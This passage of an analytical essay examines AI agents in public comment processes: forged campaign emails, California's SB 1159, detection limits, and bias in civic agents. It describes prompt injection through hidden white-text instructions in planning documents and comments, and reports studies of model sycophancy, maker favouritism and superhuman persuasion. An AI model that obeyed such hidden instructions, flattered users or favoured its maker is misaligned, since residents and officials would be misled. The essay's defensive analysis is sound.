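Those three came from a very small check. The district contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails, and five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message and three denied it. The number of disputed emails among the 172 could therefore be anything from 3 to 170. Even if the five were a random sample of all the senders, the true share of forgeries could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 95 percent. They probably weren't random, since people who learn that their names were used without permission may be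 more likely to reply than people who remember sending the email.

Staff also found an email thanking the district's executive officer for opposing a rule his agency had written, and several messages sent from a single CiviClick address under different people's names. The shared address looks bad but might just be how the platform delivers mail. The district told Takemura it could not draw a conclusion about the whole batch. Answers from even 100 randomly chosen senders would have narrowed the range to about ten percentage points either way.

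The effect on the vote is uncertain too. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink, a consultant who gains from looking effective, said in a sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference". The rules would have passed if two members had voted differently, so a modest influence could have been decisive. But almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had warned the board that he would challenge them in court. None of the reports quotes a board member who changed sides because of the emails.

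### Forgery, hired campaigns and residents' own tools

The evidence of forgery is stronger around San Francisco, where the regional air district was considering rules to replace gas water heaters with electric ones. A business group, the Bay Area Council, had organised a campaign that emailed board members through Speak4, another platform that advertises AI. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026), citing the San Francisco Chronicle, reports that at least ten of the messages were sent in people's names without their consent. A San Pablo resident told the Chronicle, "I never wrote the letter."

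Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that the software company sent at least 85 emails. She also reports that the district's staff recommended delaying the rule by a year, and that Chevron gave the Bay Area Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. This payment is weak evidence that Chevron paid for the emails, because Takemura dates them to 2025. The Council did not tell Green what the money was for.

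In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, and the supposed senders had no idea what the commissioners were talking about. CiviClick was also involved in that campaign. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes seemingly fake feedback against renewable energy in several parts of the country. All these reports concern campaigns on the fossil-fuel side, and none describes anyone checking the other side's emails.

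People forged public comments for years before language models existed. When the Federal Communications Commission repealed its net neutrality rules in 2017, bots filed comments under the names of dead people, according to Techdirt's *Fake Comments Are Plaguing Government Agencies And Nobody Much Seems To Care* (2018). With AI, each forged message can now have its own wording and its own made-up details about the sender's family.

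A hired campaign is different if everyone named in it agreed to take part. Unions, churches and environmental groups have long drafted letters for their members to sign. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, pointed out to the California committee that advocates can legitimately send thousands of comments, and that officials have no clear way to tell these from fakes. Officials still learn less from such a campaign than its size suggests, because the organiser chose the subject, the timing and usually the words. If Clevinger's figures are right, his company also reached some 480,000 people who did nothing. Their silence doesn't show that they supported the rules, but it does make the 20,000 weaker evidence of widespread opposition.

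Residents can also use AI for themselves. Hannah and Paul George, a couple from Kent in England, built a service called Objector after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours fighting plans to turn a nearby building into a mosque. According to a Guardian passage that the California committee quotes, Objector scans a planning application for grounds for objection and ranks them as high, medium or low impact. It then creates an objection letter, a speech for the planning committee, and a video to "influence councillors".

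The Guardian's version of the service is close to the civic agent that a tenant in Sarasota might want. It begins with a person who is upset about a particular building, so the objection is hers even if she wrote little of the letter. The standing objection that Planning Magazine describes, apparently from the same service, is much further from what that tenant might want.

The neighbour's reasons for objecting are harder to be sure of. An AI tool that searches for policy grounds will find some for almost any objection, so a planner who reads three paragraphs about parking can't tell whether parking is what bothers her. Good planning lawyers also find such grounds for their clients, but few neighbours could afford one. When everyone can get this help, officials will receive more legally relevant arguments and fewer that reveal what people actually mind.

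### What effort used to show

An official can learn a fact from a comment, such as that a street floods, or a reason, such as that the county's plan forbids heavy industry on the site. The value of either depends little on how long the comment took to write. A report of flooding can be accurate whether a resident or her agent wrote it, and the official can visit the street to check.

Comments also give officials a rough idea of how many people care about an issue and how much, but this depends heavily on comments taking effort to make. Christopher Cabaldon, the state senator who wrote SB 1159 in response to the air district cases, is a former mayor. He told Planning Magazine that public engagement relies on "some friction, some effort", and that a mayor who receives effortless comments can no longer tell what matters to people.

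Economists call this kind of effort a costly signal. It reveals something about how much a person cares, because someone who cared less would not have made it. In the terms of Martin and Venugopal's model, a comment that took an hour shows that the expected benefit and the satisfaction of speaking up were together worth at least an hour to the writer. If an agent reduces the time and effort to almost nothing, the comment shows only that the benefit and satisfaction were worth more than nothing, which is true for nearly everyone who has an opinion.

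Suppose a city plans a bus depot whose noise and fumes would seriously harm 300 neighbours. Another 4,000 residents mildly favour it because their buses would come a little more often. When a comment takes an hour to write, half of the neighbours write one, but only 1 percent of the passengers do. Later, agents comment for half of each group. The numbers are invented.

| | Against the depot | For the depot | Share in favour |
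|---|---|---|---|
| All affected residents | 300 | 4,000 | 93% |
| Comments when writing takes an hour | 150 | 40 | 21% |
| Comments when agents write | 150 | 2,000 | 93% |

With agents, the comments match opinion in the city exactly, whereas before they badly distorted it. But an official could infer from the old distortion that the opponents had much more at stake, because a neighbour was 50 times as likely to write as a passenger. In the agents' comments, a neighbour who won't be able to sleep counts the same as a passenger who will save two minutes.

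The change would be slightly smaller than the table shows, because people without agents would still write by hand. If they did so at the old rates, 225 neighbours and 2,020 passengers would comment, and 90 percent of the comments would favour the depot.

Which set of comments is the better guide depends on how much the depot would harm each neighbour. If the city adds up the gains and losses of 4,000 passengers and 300 neighbours, the depot is worth building as long as each neighbour loses less than about 13 times what each passenger gains. The hour-long comments are therefore the better guide if each neighbour loses 50 times as much, and the agents' comments are better if each loses only five times as much. The official cannot work out the size of the loss by counting comments, but might be able to judge it from a neighbour's description of the noise in her bedroom.

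Effort was never a reliable measure of concern, though. A retired homeowner can spare an hour more easily than a nurse with small children, and the speakers at California council meetings are older and more likely to own their homes than other voters. Officials mistook some of this spare time for strong feeling. Organised campaigns also let people comment in a few seconds long before AI agents were available.

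Sanchez suggests that a ballot is probably the most verified form of public comment, because nobody can produce 20,000 votes overnight. A ballot would solve the forgery problem in the depot case, but it would not show how strongly each voter feels. If everyone affected voted, the neighbours would lose by 4,000 to 300.

If agents could state how strongly their users feel, they would soon report strong feelings about everything, because strong wording takes no effort. A city could make residents prioritise by giving each of them, say, 100 points a year to spread over all its decisions. If each of the 150 neighbours with agents spent 60 points on the depot and each of the 2,000 passengers spent one, the neighbours would lead by 9,000 points to 2,000. The scheme would need a reliable way to stop people from opening several accounts.

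Attending in person still takes time and effort, and some officials notice when people do it. In the Orange County Board of Supervisors' *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling* (2025), county officials who sit on the South Coast board credited its vote to more than 250 people who "spoke out" against the rules. They overstated the opposition, since the Los Angeles Times reported that about 250 people joined the meeting and that some rallied in favour of the rules. As agents make written comments easier to produce, officials may well give more weight to the people who attend, the unrepresentative group that agents were supposed to balance.

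### Can officials tell who wrote a comment?

Two early experiments suggested that officials can't tell from the text of a comment whether a person or a language model wrote it. In one, in 2019, Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used a language model to write comments on Idaho's proposal to change its Medicaid programme and submitted them to a federal website. He asked people to sort such comments from human ones, and they did about as well as if they had guessed. He then told the agency what he had done so that it could discard the comments he had submitted.

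In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell, sent advocacy emails to state legislators across the country, some written by students and the rest by the language model GPT-3. Legislators answered GPT-3's emails almost as often as the students'. A reply shows only that an office thought a message worth answering, so the experiment is better evidence about how officials respond than about what they can detect. It is also dated, because today's models write far better.

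*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that these users can accurately detect AI-generated text. They noticed signs such as predictable sentence patterns, faultless grammar, stiff quotations and tidy, optimistic conclusions. A clerk who uses chatbots every day might therefore spot a comment that came straight from one. But the clerk could miss comments from an agent that has learned to avoid these habits, or wrongly suspect a careful human writer who has several of them.

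Software has similar trouble. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) notes that paraphrasing and translation can defeat AI-text detectors, and that the detectors can wrongly flag some groups of authors more than others. An office that discarded comments with a machine-like style might throw away one from a resident who writes in Vietnamese and has her agent translate, even though she is one of the people agents could help most.

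Officials usually need to know whether the named person exists and agreed to the message, rather than who or what wrote it. The resident of San Pablo would have been just as angry if a person had forged his letter, and a translated comment that its sender has checked is as genuine as one she wrote by hand. Officials can't confirm a sender's existence or consent by reading the comment, but the commissioners in North Carolina found out by writing back.

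Officials can also identify fake comments by how they are submitted. In late 2023 the UK government consulted the public on its plans for a "smokefree generation" and for restricting disposable vapes. It received 118,756 responses and rejected 90,835 of them as the work of bots. According to the government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), the rejected responses did not follow the path through the online form that a person would take. Many were duplicates that came in rapid bursts from a few internet addresses.

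Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, who study the tobacco industry's influence on health policy, later obtained the rejected answers through a freedom of information request. None contained a written comment. All but two of the bots had answered only three questions, and almost all opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. With the bots included, 81.3 percent of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions, while 79.6 percent of the remaining respondents supported them. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) notes that Maani and Gilmore could not check the government's sorting and don't know who sent the responses or with what technology. The Guardian attributed them to AI bots, but a simple script could have ticked the answers to three questions.

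The government removed the fakes and went ahead with the ban, so its defences worked against a crude attack. An agent that opened the form in a browser, answered every question at human speed and added a paragraph about giving up smoking would have passed both tests the government described. Maani told the Guardian that nobody knows about the campaigns that officials fail to catch. The known cases are therefore probably the clumsy ones, and officials can't use them to estimate how common skilful campaigns are.

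### Weighing reasons instead of counting heads

One reply is that officials should have judged the comments by their arguments instead of counting them. Rulemaking in California is already supposed to work this way, since an agency needs to answer an objection only once, even if it receives a thousand copies. If the South Coast board had ignored the number of emails and asked whether any of them made a good argument about the cost of heat pumps, the forged names would hardly have mattered.

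This is right as far as facts and arguments go. It also protects people with few allies, because a neighbour who finds a mistake in the noise study doesn't need anyone else to sign her letter. For zoning hearings, where decisions must rest on evidence, the law already requires something close to this.

But officials also count comments, even when they have good reasons to read them. The British government's response gives percentages for and against on many questions and stresses that a "large majority" supported its main proposal. The South Coast rules went to a board of elected and appointed officials, who had to judge whether millions of households would accept paying more for a gas heater. The number of people who object is relevant to that judgement. An opinion poll of a random sample would measure it far better than an inbox could, and the board might have learned more from a poll costing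 a few thousand dollars than from all 20,000 emails. A small town can't run a poll for every item, but it could for the two or three a year that fill the meeting room.

Agents also make it harder to weigh reasons, because they can mass-produce reasons as well as comments. An agency can group form letters because they look alike. Clevinger's company offers to personalise messages so that they look different, and staff then have to read each one to discover that it repeats the same objection. At two minutes per email, 20,000 emails would take one person nearly 17 working weeks. Worse, some of the facts may be false. If forty comments mention flooding on Alderman Street, somebody has to find out whether the commenters saw it themselves or their agents all took it from the same old drainage report.

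### When software reads the comments

Agencies will use AI to sort through these comments, and some have begun. California is using it on public feedback about how AI affects jobs, according to Planning Magazine. The British vaping consultation offers a more detailed example. People could write up to 300 words in each of 27 boxes, and 27,025 individuals took part. Software grouped their written answers by the words they had in common. At least two officials then reviewed each group of words with a sample of quotations and decided what the theme was. The department sorted the 896 responses from organisations into themes by hand.

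Organisations tend to send longer and more technical answers, so it is understandable that their submissions were treated differently. But this meant that a trade association could expect a person to read its submission, while a member of the public's comment would probably be grouped with others under a theme.

Grouping comments by common words works well for finding out what most people talk about, but badly for the most valuable comments, which only one person could have made. Suppose the renter tells her agent that a bus lane would stop her elderly mother from visiting, because the nearest other parking is up a steep hill. The agent turns this into 400 polished words about accessibility, which the city's software then groups with 212 other comments under "parking concerns". The transport department never learns about the hill, so it knows less than if it had read her one sentence.

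Agents on both sides could make this worse by adapting to each other. Once people know that a city's software counts themes, their agents will write whatever the software counts as a theme, and a dishonest agent might hide instructions to the software in its comment. In response, a city could take some fairly inexpensive steps. It could ask for one short statement in the resident's own words, and have staff read every comment that fits no group and a random sample of the rest. It could also plant a few test comments, each containing a fact officials would want to know, and check whether the fact reaches any of them.

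Officials are also starting to write with AI. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, trained a classifier on older parliamentary documents and AI-written versions of them. When they applied it to recent texts from the British and Swedish parliaments, they found that undisclosed AI writing had risen steadily since 2022. Some of the rise could come from politicians picking up the style of chatbots, which the classifier might mistake for AI writing. Still, AI may before long write both a resident's letter to her representative and the reply she gets.

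Automating replies on both sides would remove a check that has caught forgeries. The fake pipeline emails in North Carolina came to light because two commissioners replied to their constituents, who were puzzled. If the commissioners' software had sent the replies and the residents' agents had politely acknowledged and filed them, the forgery would probably have gone undetected.

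## What does the law allow an agent to do?

California responded to the air district emails with Senate Bill 1159, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 (Chapter 863, Statutes of 2026). The law lets residents use agents for their own dealings with government, within a vague limit on volume, but gives the agents no right to be heard. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 under the state's general rule, because it has no urgency clause and sets no starting date.

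### Who counts as a person

Seven California laws give rights to a "person", an "interested person" or a "member of the public". They cover public records, the legislature's own records, local meetings, state meetings, rulemaking and administrative hearings, environmental review, and coastal development. SB 1159 adds to each law a provision that such terms do not include "artificial intelligence systems, autonomous agents, or robots, whether physical or digital". Its findings base this exclusion partly on the risk that such systems will flood public processes and partly on the claim that participants need consciousness and moral agency.

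Each of these rights obliges somebody to act. An agency has ten days to decide whether it must release records a person requests. A council must let members of the public speak at its regular meetings. Opponents of a project can generally sue under the environmental review law only on grounds that a person raised before the agency finished taking comments. If the only letter about a flooded wetland came from an AI acting for nobody, a court might hold that no person had raised the issue, and the neighbours could permanently lose the ability to sue over it.

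An agency may still listen to an AI. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), an announcement from Newsom's office, overstates the law when it says that comments at local meetings must come from "real people, not AI bots". Companies and associations also still count as persons. When a senator asked in March how anyone would enforce the bill, its author, Christopher Cabaldon, replied that there was "nothing to enforce", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2026). At that stage the bill only released agencies from a duty.

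### How the protection for personal use got in

The first version did not mention residents who use AI themselves. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) gives the dates of three sets of amendments.

| Date in 2026 | Main content or change |
|---|---|
| 18 February | Excludes AI from "person" under six laws, through one general section |
| 25 March | Writes the exclusion into each law separately |
| 9 June | Drops the state's campaign and ethics law, adds the coastal law and the legislature's records law, and lets agencies use detection tools |
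| 25 June | Protects personal use of AI and forbids using AI to pretend that a person took part |

The March change was technical. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026) explains that a general section would have amended the other laws only by reference. That month, the Bay Area radio station KALW (2026) reported that agencies would be able to disregard AI-generated comments, which was a fair reading of the bill at the time. The bill still had no protection for personal use when the Senate passed it 38 to 0 in May.

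In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that no government agency was treating AI systems as people, so it was unclear what the bill would do. The committee asked for wording that would distinguish helpful uses, such as those by disabled residents, from fraud, and Cabaldon accepted. The Assembly then passed the bill 74 to 0, and the Senate approved the changes 37 to 0.

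The June wording preserves a natural person's freedom to use AI or autonomous agents "to facilitate the person's own engagement with a governmental agency", provided the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". Whether a person took part therefore matters more than who wrote the words.

The other June addition forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to make a false claim that a natural person appeared before an agency, sent it information or otherwise engaged with it. The law sets no penalty. Breaking the rule is probably not a crime, because the official summary of a California bill that creates a crime normally notes a new burden on local authorities, and the summary of SB 1159 lists none. A public prosecutor could perhaps sue a campaign company under the state's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices. A company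 that forged letters with an ordinary mail-merge program would not break this rule, because it used no AI.

### The case for the law and against it

Cities and counties supplied most of the support, and their best argument was that agents could overwhelm staff with records requests. Answering a request takes more work than skimming a public comment, because staff must search files and remove confidential material. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026) estimates that a motivated person might file dozens of requests in a year, while an agent could file thousands in an afternoon. Michael Silva, the vice mayor of Vacaville, told legislators that his city clerk would have to answer a bot's requests while a local reporter waited for a response to his own.

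Supporters also worried that future floods of comments would be harder to trace. Gabriela Fazio of the Sierra Club argued that the air district campaigns at least had a client, a contract and a company, whereas someone running many agents at home might leave no paper trail. Her fear is reasonable, but SB 1159 gives agencies no new way to trace anybody. In *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)*, a letter of support from the philanthropic group Omidyar Network, Deb (2026) hopes the law will keep machines from inflating public support or opposition. It will do this only where officials can tell which submissions had no person behind them.

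Oakland Privacy feared that officials would dismiss unwelcome speech by saying "you're not human, you're an AI". The First Amendment Coalition, which campaigns for free speech and open government, expected agencies to question people about how they wrote their requests, which might deter some of them. It was also concerned for reporters and researchers who send the same request to many agencies. Both groups argued that agencies could already ask people to narrow burdensome requests.

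The June amendments met some of these objections. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy told the Assembly committee that they had mostly settled her group's privacy concerns, according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing. She still asked for a no vote, partly because the bill treated public comments and records requests alike. A commenter has only a right to be heard, she said, but someone who asks for a record has a right to get it. She seems to be right about this. The record is the same whoever asks for it, and a user whose agent's request fails can resend it under her own name.

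Some local governments wanted people to declare under penalty of perjury that they were human. Cabaldon refused, saying he did not want to make people prove it. He told the committee that the burden would be on the agency, which had better be "airtight sure" before it ignored anyone. That standard is sensible, but it appears only in his testimony, and the law contains no standard of proof.

It does let agencies check for AI with "disclosure verification tools", which another state law requires large AI companies to provide for free. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, these tools cover audio, images and video, and each one checks for content from its own company's systems. They might expose a synthetic speaker on Zoom, but they would be little use on 20,000 emails.

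Senator Suzette Martinez Valladares asked in March whether a city might violate the First Amendment if its software screened out a real person. Cabaldon agreed that this needed work, and asked what would happen to the other 1 percent if the software was right 99 percent of the time. He had earlier imagined 20,000 messages from bots and 2,000 from people organised by a union or a clean-air group. Software that was 99 percent accurate on both would let through 200 messages from bots and discard 20 from people. The final law includes no way for those 20 people to appeal and no protection for the city if they sue.

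The law would not necessarily have changed much at the South Coast air district either. Cabaldon promised in *Bill to Stop AI Bots from Flooding Public Comment Moves Forward* to protect Californians from interest groups with "expensive bot armies", but he told the Assembly committee that a one-click letter from an advocacy group's website is fully legal, even if the sender spends one second on it. If everyone named in the 20,000 emails had clicked a button, the district would have had to treat them all as members of the public.

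### Four uses of an agent

Suppose the renter who faces a new bus lane lives in California. Her agent drafts a letter to the city council, and she reads it and tells the agent to send it. This is legal, and the council must treat the letter like any other. Cabaldon described almost the same case, saying that a person could type three words into a form, let software write the rest and press send.

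If the agent sends forty letters a month, each to a different body, it sends 480 a year, far more than almost anyone writes. "Ordinary participation" more plausibly means what a keen person could manage without an agent, like the city hall regulars Oakland Privacy mentioned, who ask to speak on every item. If it meant what a typical resident does, even two letters might be too many, since so few residents comment at all.

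The wording also helps her, because it refers to a person's engagement with "a governmental agency", in the singular. The natural way to count is therefore agency by agency, and each agency has received one letter, which is ordinary. This reading would also protect a reporter who sends one records request to each of California's more than 480 cities. A clerk could hardly apply any other test, because clerks see only the letters that reach their own office.

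Whether the renter approved the forty letters is a harder question. If she read each one, they are hers. If she told the agent in January to oppose every bus lane and then forgot about it, the law is unclear, and so was Cabaldon. He objected to agents that are "only loosely connected" to a person's aim and carry out tasks that nobody has approved, but later in the same hearing he said the bill would not apply if a person had directed the engagement "in the most remote way possible". A standing instruction fits both descriptions. California courts give limited weight to one legislator's statements about a bill, even its author's, so a judge would have to decide what "the person's own engagement" means.

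Exceeding the limit on volume has no stated consequence either. The clause describes what the law does not prohibit, but the surrounding text only defines who is a person and prohibits nothing. An agency might argue that a user who exceeds the limit loses her protection, and that the agency may treat the excess as the work of a machine. She could reply that she is still a person and that everything she sent came from her.

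In the third case, the renter is at work and her agent joins the council's video call to speak for her. If it introduces itself as an AI, it deceives no one, but it has no right to a turn because it is not a member of the public. She could argue that the agent is her means of taking part. However, the Brown Act gives members of the public a chance to address the council "directly", and a council could reasonably conclude that speaking through an agent is not direct. A resident who cannot speak and types her comments into a voice synthesiser has a much stronger case, because the law expressly protects assistive technology and she is present. Between these two cases is a woman with severe anxiety who writes a statement, watches the meeting and lets her agent read it. She probably has a stronger argument than the council would, but the text of the Act does not settle the question.

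Even with the renter's permission, an agent that used her face and voice without disclosing that it was an agent would be representing that a natural person had appeared when none had. The new ban forbids this if she or the company knew. Her consent can make a letter sent in her name genuine, but it doesn't mean she attended the meeting. An older California law against deceptive bots would not apply, because it covers only sales and votes in elections. A bill to make bots identify themselves more generally was in a Senate committee in April.

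In many smaller cities the question will not come up, because the council has stopped taking remote comment.

An agent that only listens and reports raises the fewest legal problems. Anyone can read a posted agenda or play a public webcast, and software needs no legal right to do it. If the agent joins a video call as a separate attendee, it has no right to be there, so a clerk could remove it. The Brown Act lets any person who attends a meeting record it unless the recording disrupts the proceedings, so the renter could run an AI note-taker on her own laptop while she attends. The city's own recording is a public record, so she could also request it afterwards. If her agent sends the request, the limit on volume applies again.

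### Could an agent be a representative?

California's rulemaking law already lets people participate through a representative. When an agency schedules no hearing on a proposed regulation, it must accept written comments from any interested person "or his or her duly authorized representative". Either can also require a hearing by requesting one in writing at least 15 days before the comment period ends. Lawyers and trade associations routinely do this kind of work.

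After SB 1159, an AI agent probably cannot be such a representative. The exclusion covers "any other similar terms" for those who may engage with agencies, and a representative who files comments is surely engaging with them. The older law of agency supports the same conclusion, since California's Civil Code allows any "person" to act as an agent for another and does not mention software.

The renter may not need the agent to hold that title. She is the interested person, and the agent could be a tool she uses to comment, like her email program. California's electronic contract law similarly allows two people's programs to make a binding contract even if neither person reviewed what the programs did.

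The difference matters when her AI agent makes an argument she has not read. A human representative can do this, and the state agency must still respond to the argument, because his client authorised him to speak. But the AI agent's comment counts only if it is still her own engagement. She could avoid the problem by reading the comment, or by authorising a neighbour who uses AI to draft it and sends it himself.

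The June amendments protect personal use by a "natural person", which may have left out associations by accident. A tenants' union is not a natural person, although it is still a person under the records law. The law never forbids organisations to use AI, so the omission may have no legal effect. But a hostile agency could cite it, so a union would be wise to have a named member approve and send each letter.

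### Free speech and the rules elsewhere

The Supreme Court held in *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984) that the First Amendment rights to speak and to petition do not require policymakers to listen or respond to anyone. California can therefore decline to process the output of software that does not act on anyone's behalf.

A resident who speaks through software has a stronger claim. Courts generally treat the comment period at a council meeting as a limited public forum, a place government has opened for speech on certain subjects. The council may restrict time and topic, but its rules must be reasonable and must not favour one viewpoint. A rule requiring speakers to appear live would probably survive a challenge. A clerk who ran detection software only on letters against the mayor's project would be discriminating by viewpoint. SB 1159 does not specify when agencies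 may run the software, so a careful city would run it on all comments or none.

Making all commenters identify themselves would be riskier. The Supreme Court protected anonymous campaign leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), and Oakland Privacy points out that the Brown Act already lets people comment under an alias. The ban on pretending that a person took part is easier to defend in court. Courts have blocked two California laws on deepfakes in elections, but those laws restricted what people could tell voters. When the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), its leading opinion distinguished that law from ordinary bans on lying to government officials.

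Florida's public comment law, which dates from 2013, lets a local board provide a form on which a resident names a representative to speak for her. The law does not explicitly require the representative to be human. A county attorney would probably assume that it does, but even then the Sarasota tenant who works on Monday mornings could send a neighbour.

In 2021, before today's AI agents, the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, made recommendations on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. It encouraged agencies to consider software that groups identical comments and checks that a human is submitting them. It also recommended that agencies let people whose names were misused ask for the comment to be removed or anonymised. That option would have helped the San Pablo resident whose letter someone forged, but SB 1159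 has no similar provision.

General laws against fraud and impersonation can also apply to people who forge comments. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on the repeal of net neutrality were fake, and three companies that had supplied some of them agreed to pay about $4.4 million. A college student who opposed the repeal filed 7.7 million of the fake comments under names that his software made up. California's new ban would not have covered him if that software was a simple random generator and not AI.

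## How can residents and officials check whom an agent serves?

An agent can have its user's permission, comply with SB 1159 and still serve somebody else. When the renter's agent explains the bus lane to her, it relies on a model that a company trained and on documents from people who support or oppose the lane. The service may also carry advertising. Any of these could bias the explanation, and she sees only the result. Officials see a letter with her name on it but can't tell whether she knows it exists.

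### The model's politics

Language models tend to lean left when they know nothing about who is asking. *PoliticsBench* (2026), which tests models in role-played scenarios, scored seven of eight models between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). The eighth, xAI's Grok, averaged about −8, which is too uncertain to count as a lean.

A model's answers to political questions shift a great deal once it has a clue about who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans are far apart. By default, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. That share fell to between 14 and 43 percent when the questioner claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85 and 93 percent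 when the questioner claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

Because a personal agent has information about its user, the model's tendency to agree with her may be a bigger problem than a fixed left-leaning bias. If she is a Republican who loves buses, an agent that has mainly picked up on her party might describe a bus lane as a waste of road space. She might not notice the error, because the explanation would sound like something other Republicans say.

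Questionnaires are also a poor guide to how models respond to concrete proposals. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) asked nine leading models to vote on 48 Swiss referendums, though one refused to answer almost all of them. The models had agreed most with left-wing parties on a general policy questionnaire, but on the referendums most of them sided more often with centrist parties. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral's model on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. An agent that rejects most proposals regardless of their politics might favour keeping the parking simply because the lane is a change.

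Answers also depended on the language of the question. GPT-5.4 answered consistently across Switzerland's four national languages 98 percent of the time, but Mistral's model did so only 50 percent of the time. A resident who talks to her agent in Vietnamese may get different advice from her English-speaking neighbour.

The companies' own tests show more favorable results. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored about 30 percent lower for bias than earlier models, and that under 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show any political bias. The second figure is low partly because few people ask politically slanted questions, whereas a civic agent deals with politics all day. OpenAI also didn't test web search, which an agent that reads agendas and local news depends on. Anthropic scored several companies' models for even-handedness in late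 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 97 percent, Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 94, and Meta's Llama 4 got 66. Newer models have since replaced most of the models tested in all these studies.

The renter can run a crude test herself by asking her agent to explain the bus lane in two new conversations, once as a bus passenger and once as a driver. The explanations may reasonably differ in emphasis, but they should give the same number of lost parking spaces.

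### Makers and sponsors

An agent may also favour the company that made it. For *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 unflattering news stories about those companies, and had other models grade how favourable the answers were. They then tested whether each company's models discussed their own maker more favourably than expected, given how those models discussed other companies and how other models discussed that maker. On a scale from 0 (no favouritism) to 1 (total favouritism), xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. They found no such favouritism in models from Google, Meta and Alibaba.

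This could matter in local politics because AI companies need data centres. A resident of Arden might well have asked an AI agent to read the Project Tango application, but she could not have known whether the agent's maker was the prospective tenant, because the tenant's name was secret. Nobody seems to have tested how models treat their makers' planning applications. The effects that Finke and Casper measured are also too small to notice in one conversation, so a user is unlikely to detect them alone. For the four companies whose models showed a bias, the newest models were the least biased. They may be fairer, or they may have detected that they were being tested.

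Advertising creates a more ordinary conflict. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft both say sponsored content should not influence their chatbots' answers. It also cites evidence that users can miss a sponsored recommendation even when the chatbot discloses it. If a builders' association sponsored a free civic agent, the agent could offer the association's form letter as the default draft. Many users would probably accept it, because people tend to accept defaults.

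Users have some defence against this. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that an instruction of roughly two dozen words stopped sponsorship from swaying recommendations in all twelve models tested, although it treats harmful sponsored products as an exception. The renter could similarly ask for a table of the arguments for and against the lane, with the person or group behind each one. This would not help if the sponsor had paid for the agent not to mention a project, since she wouldn't know to ask about it.

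A lawyer with a stake in a proposed bus lane would have a fiduciary duty to tell a client who sought advice about it. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that chatbots owe their users no such duty and proposes that they disclose conflicts of interest. A sensible minimum for a civic agent would be to warn users whenever its maker or sponsor has an interest in the item it is explaining.

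### Instructions hidden in documents

Outsiders can also try to redirect an agent by putting instructions in the documents it reads, which security researchers call prompt injection. This can work because a language model receives its user's instructions and the documents as one stream of text, and it can mistake a sentence in a document for an order. Someone who wanted the bus lane could add a line to a consultant's report telling AI agents to describe the loss of parking as minor, in white letters on a white page so the renter wouldn't see it. If forty neighbours' agents read the same report, they might all repeat the same claim, and the neighbours would take the agreement as confirmation.

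No complete fix exists yet. A developer can limit the damage by separating the part of the agent that reads documents from the part that can send anything, and by making the agent cite a page for each claim. Cities could publish agendas and reports as plain text, which would expose hidden lines. The renter should still open the page cited for the agent's main claim, especially if an applicant's consultant wrote it.

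### Could an agent change its user's mind?

A user can correct an agent that misreports her view, but it is much harder for her to notice when the agent has persuaded her to adopt the view it reports.

AI systems are persuasive enough to change people's minds about policy. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change others' minds about British policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had paid time to prepare. The table shows how far opinions moved on a 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat.

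| Human persuaders | Change they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI seems to win by writing more, and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, the coached debaters tied with it. The AI's lead was larger among people who knew less about the issue, and few residents know much about a rezoning before it affects their street. The London School of Economics describes experiments with almost 77,000 people in which the arguments with the most facts were the most persuasive but tended to be less accurate.

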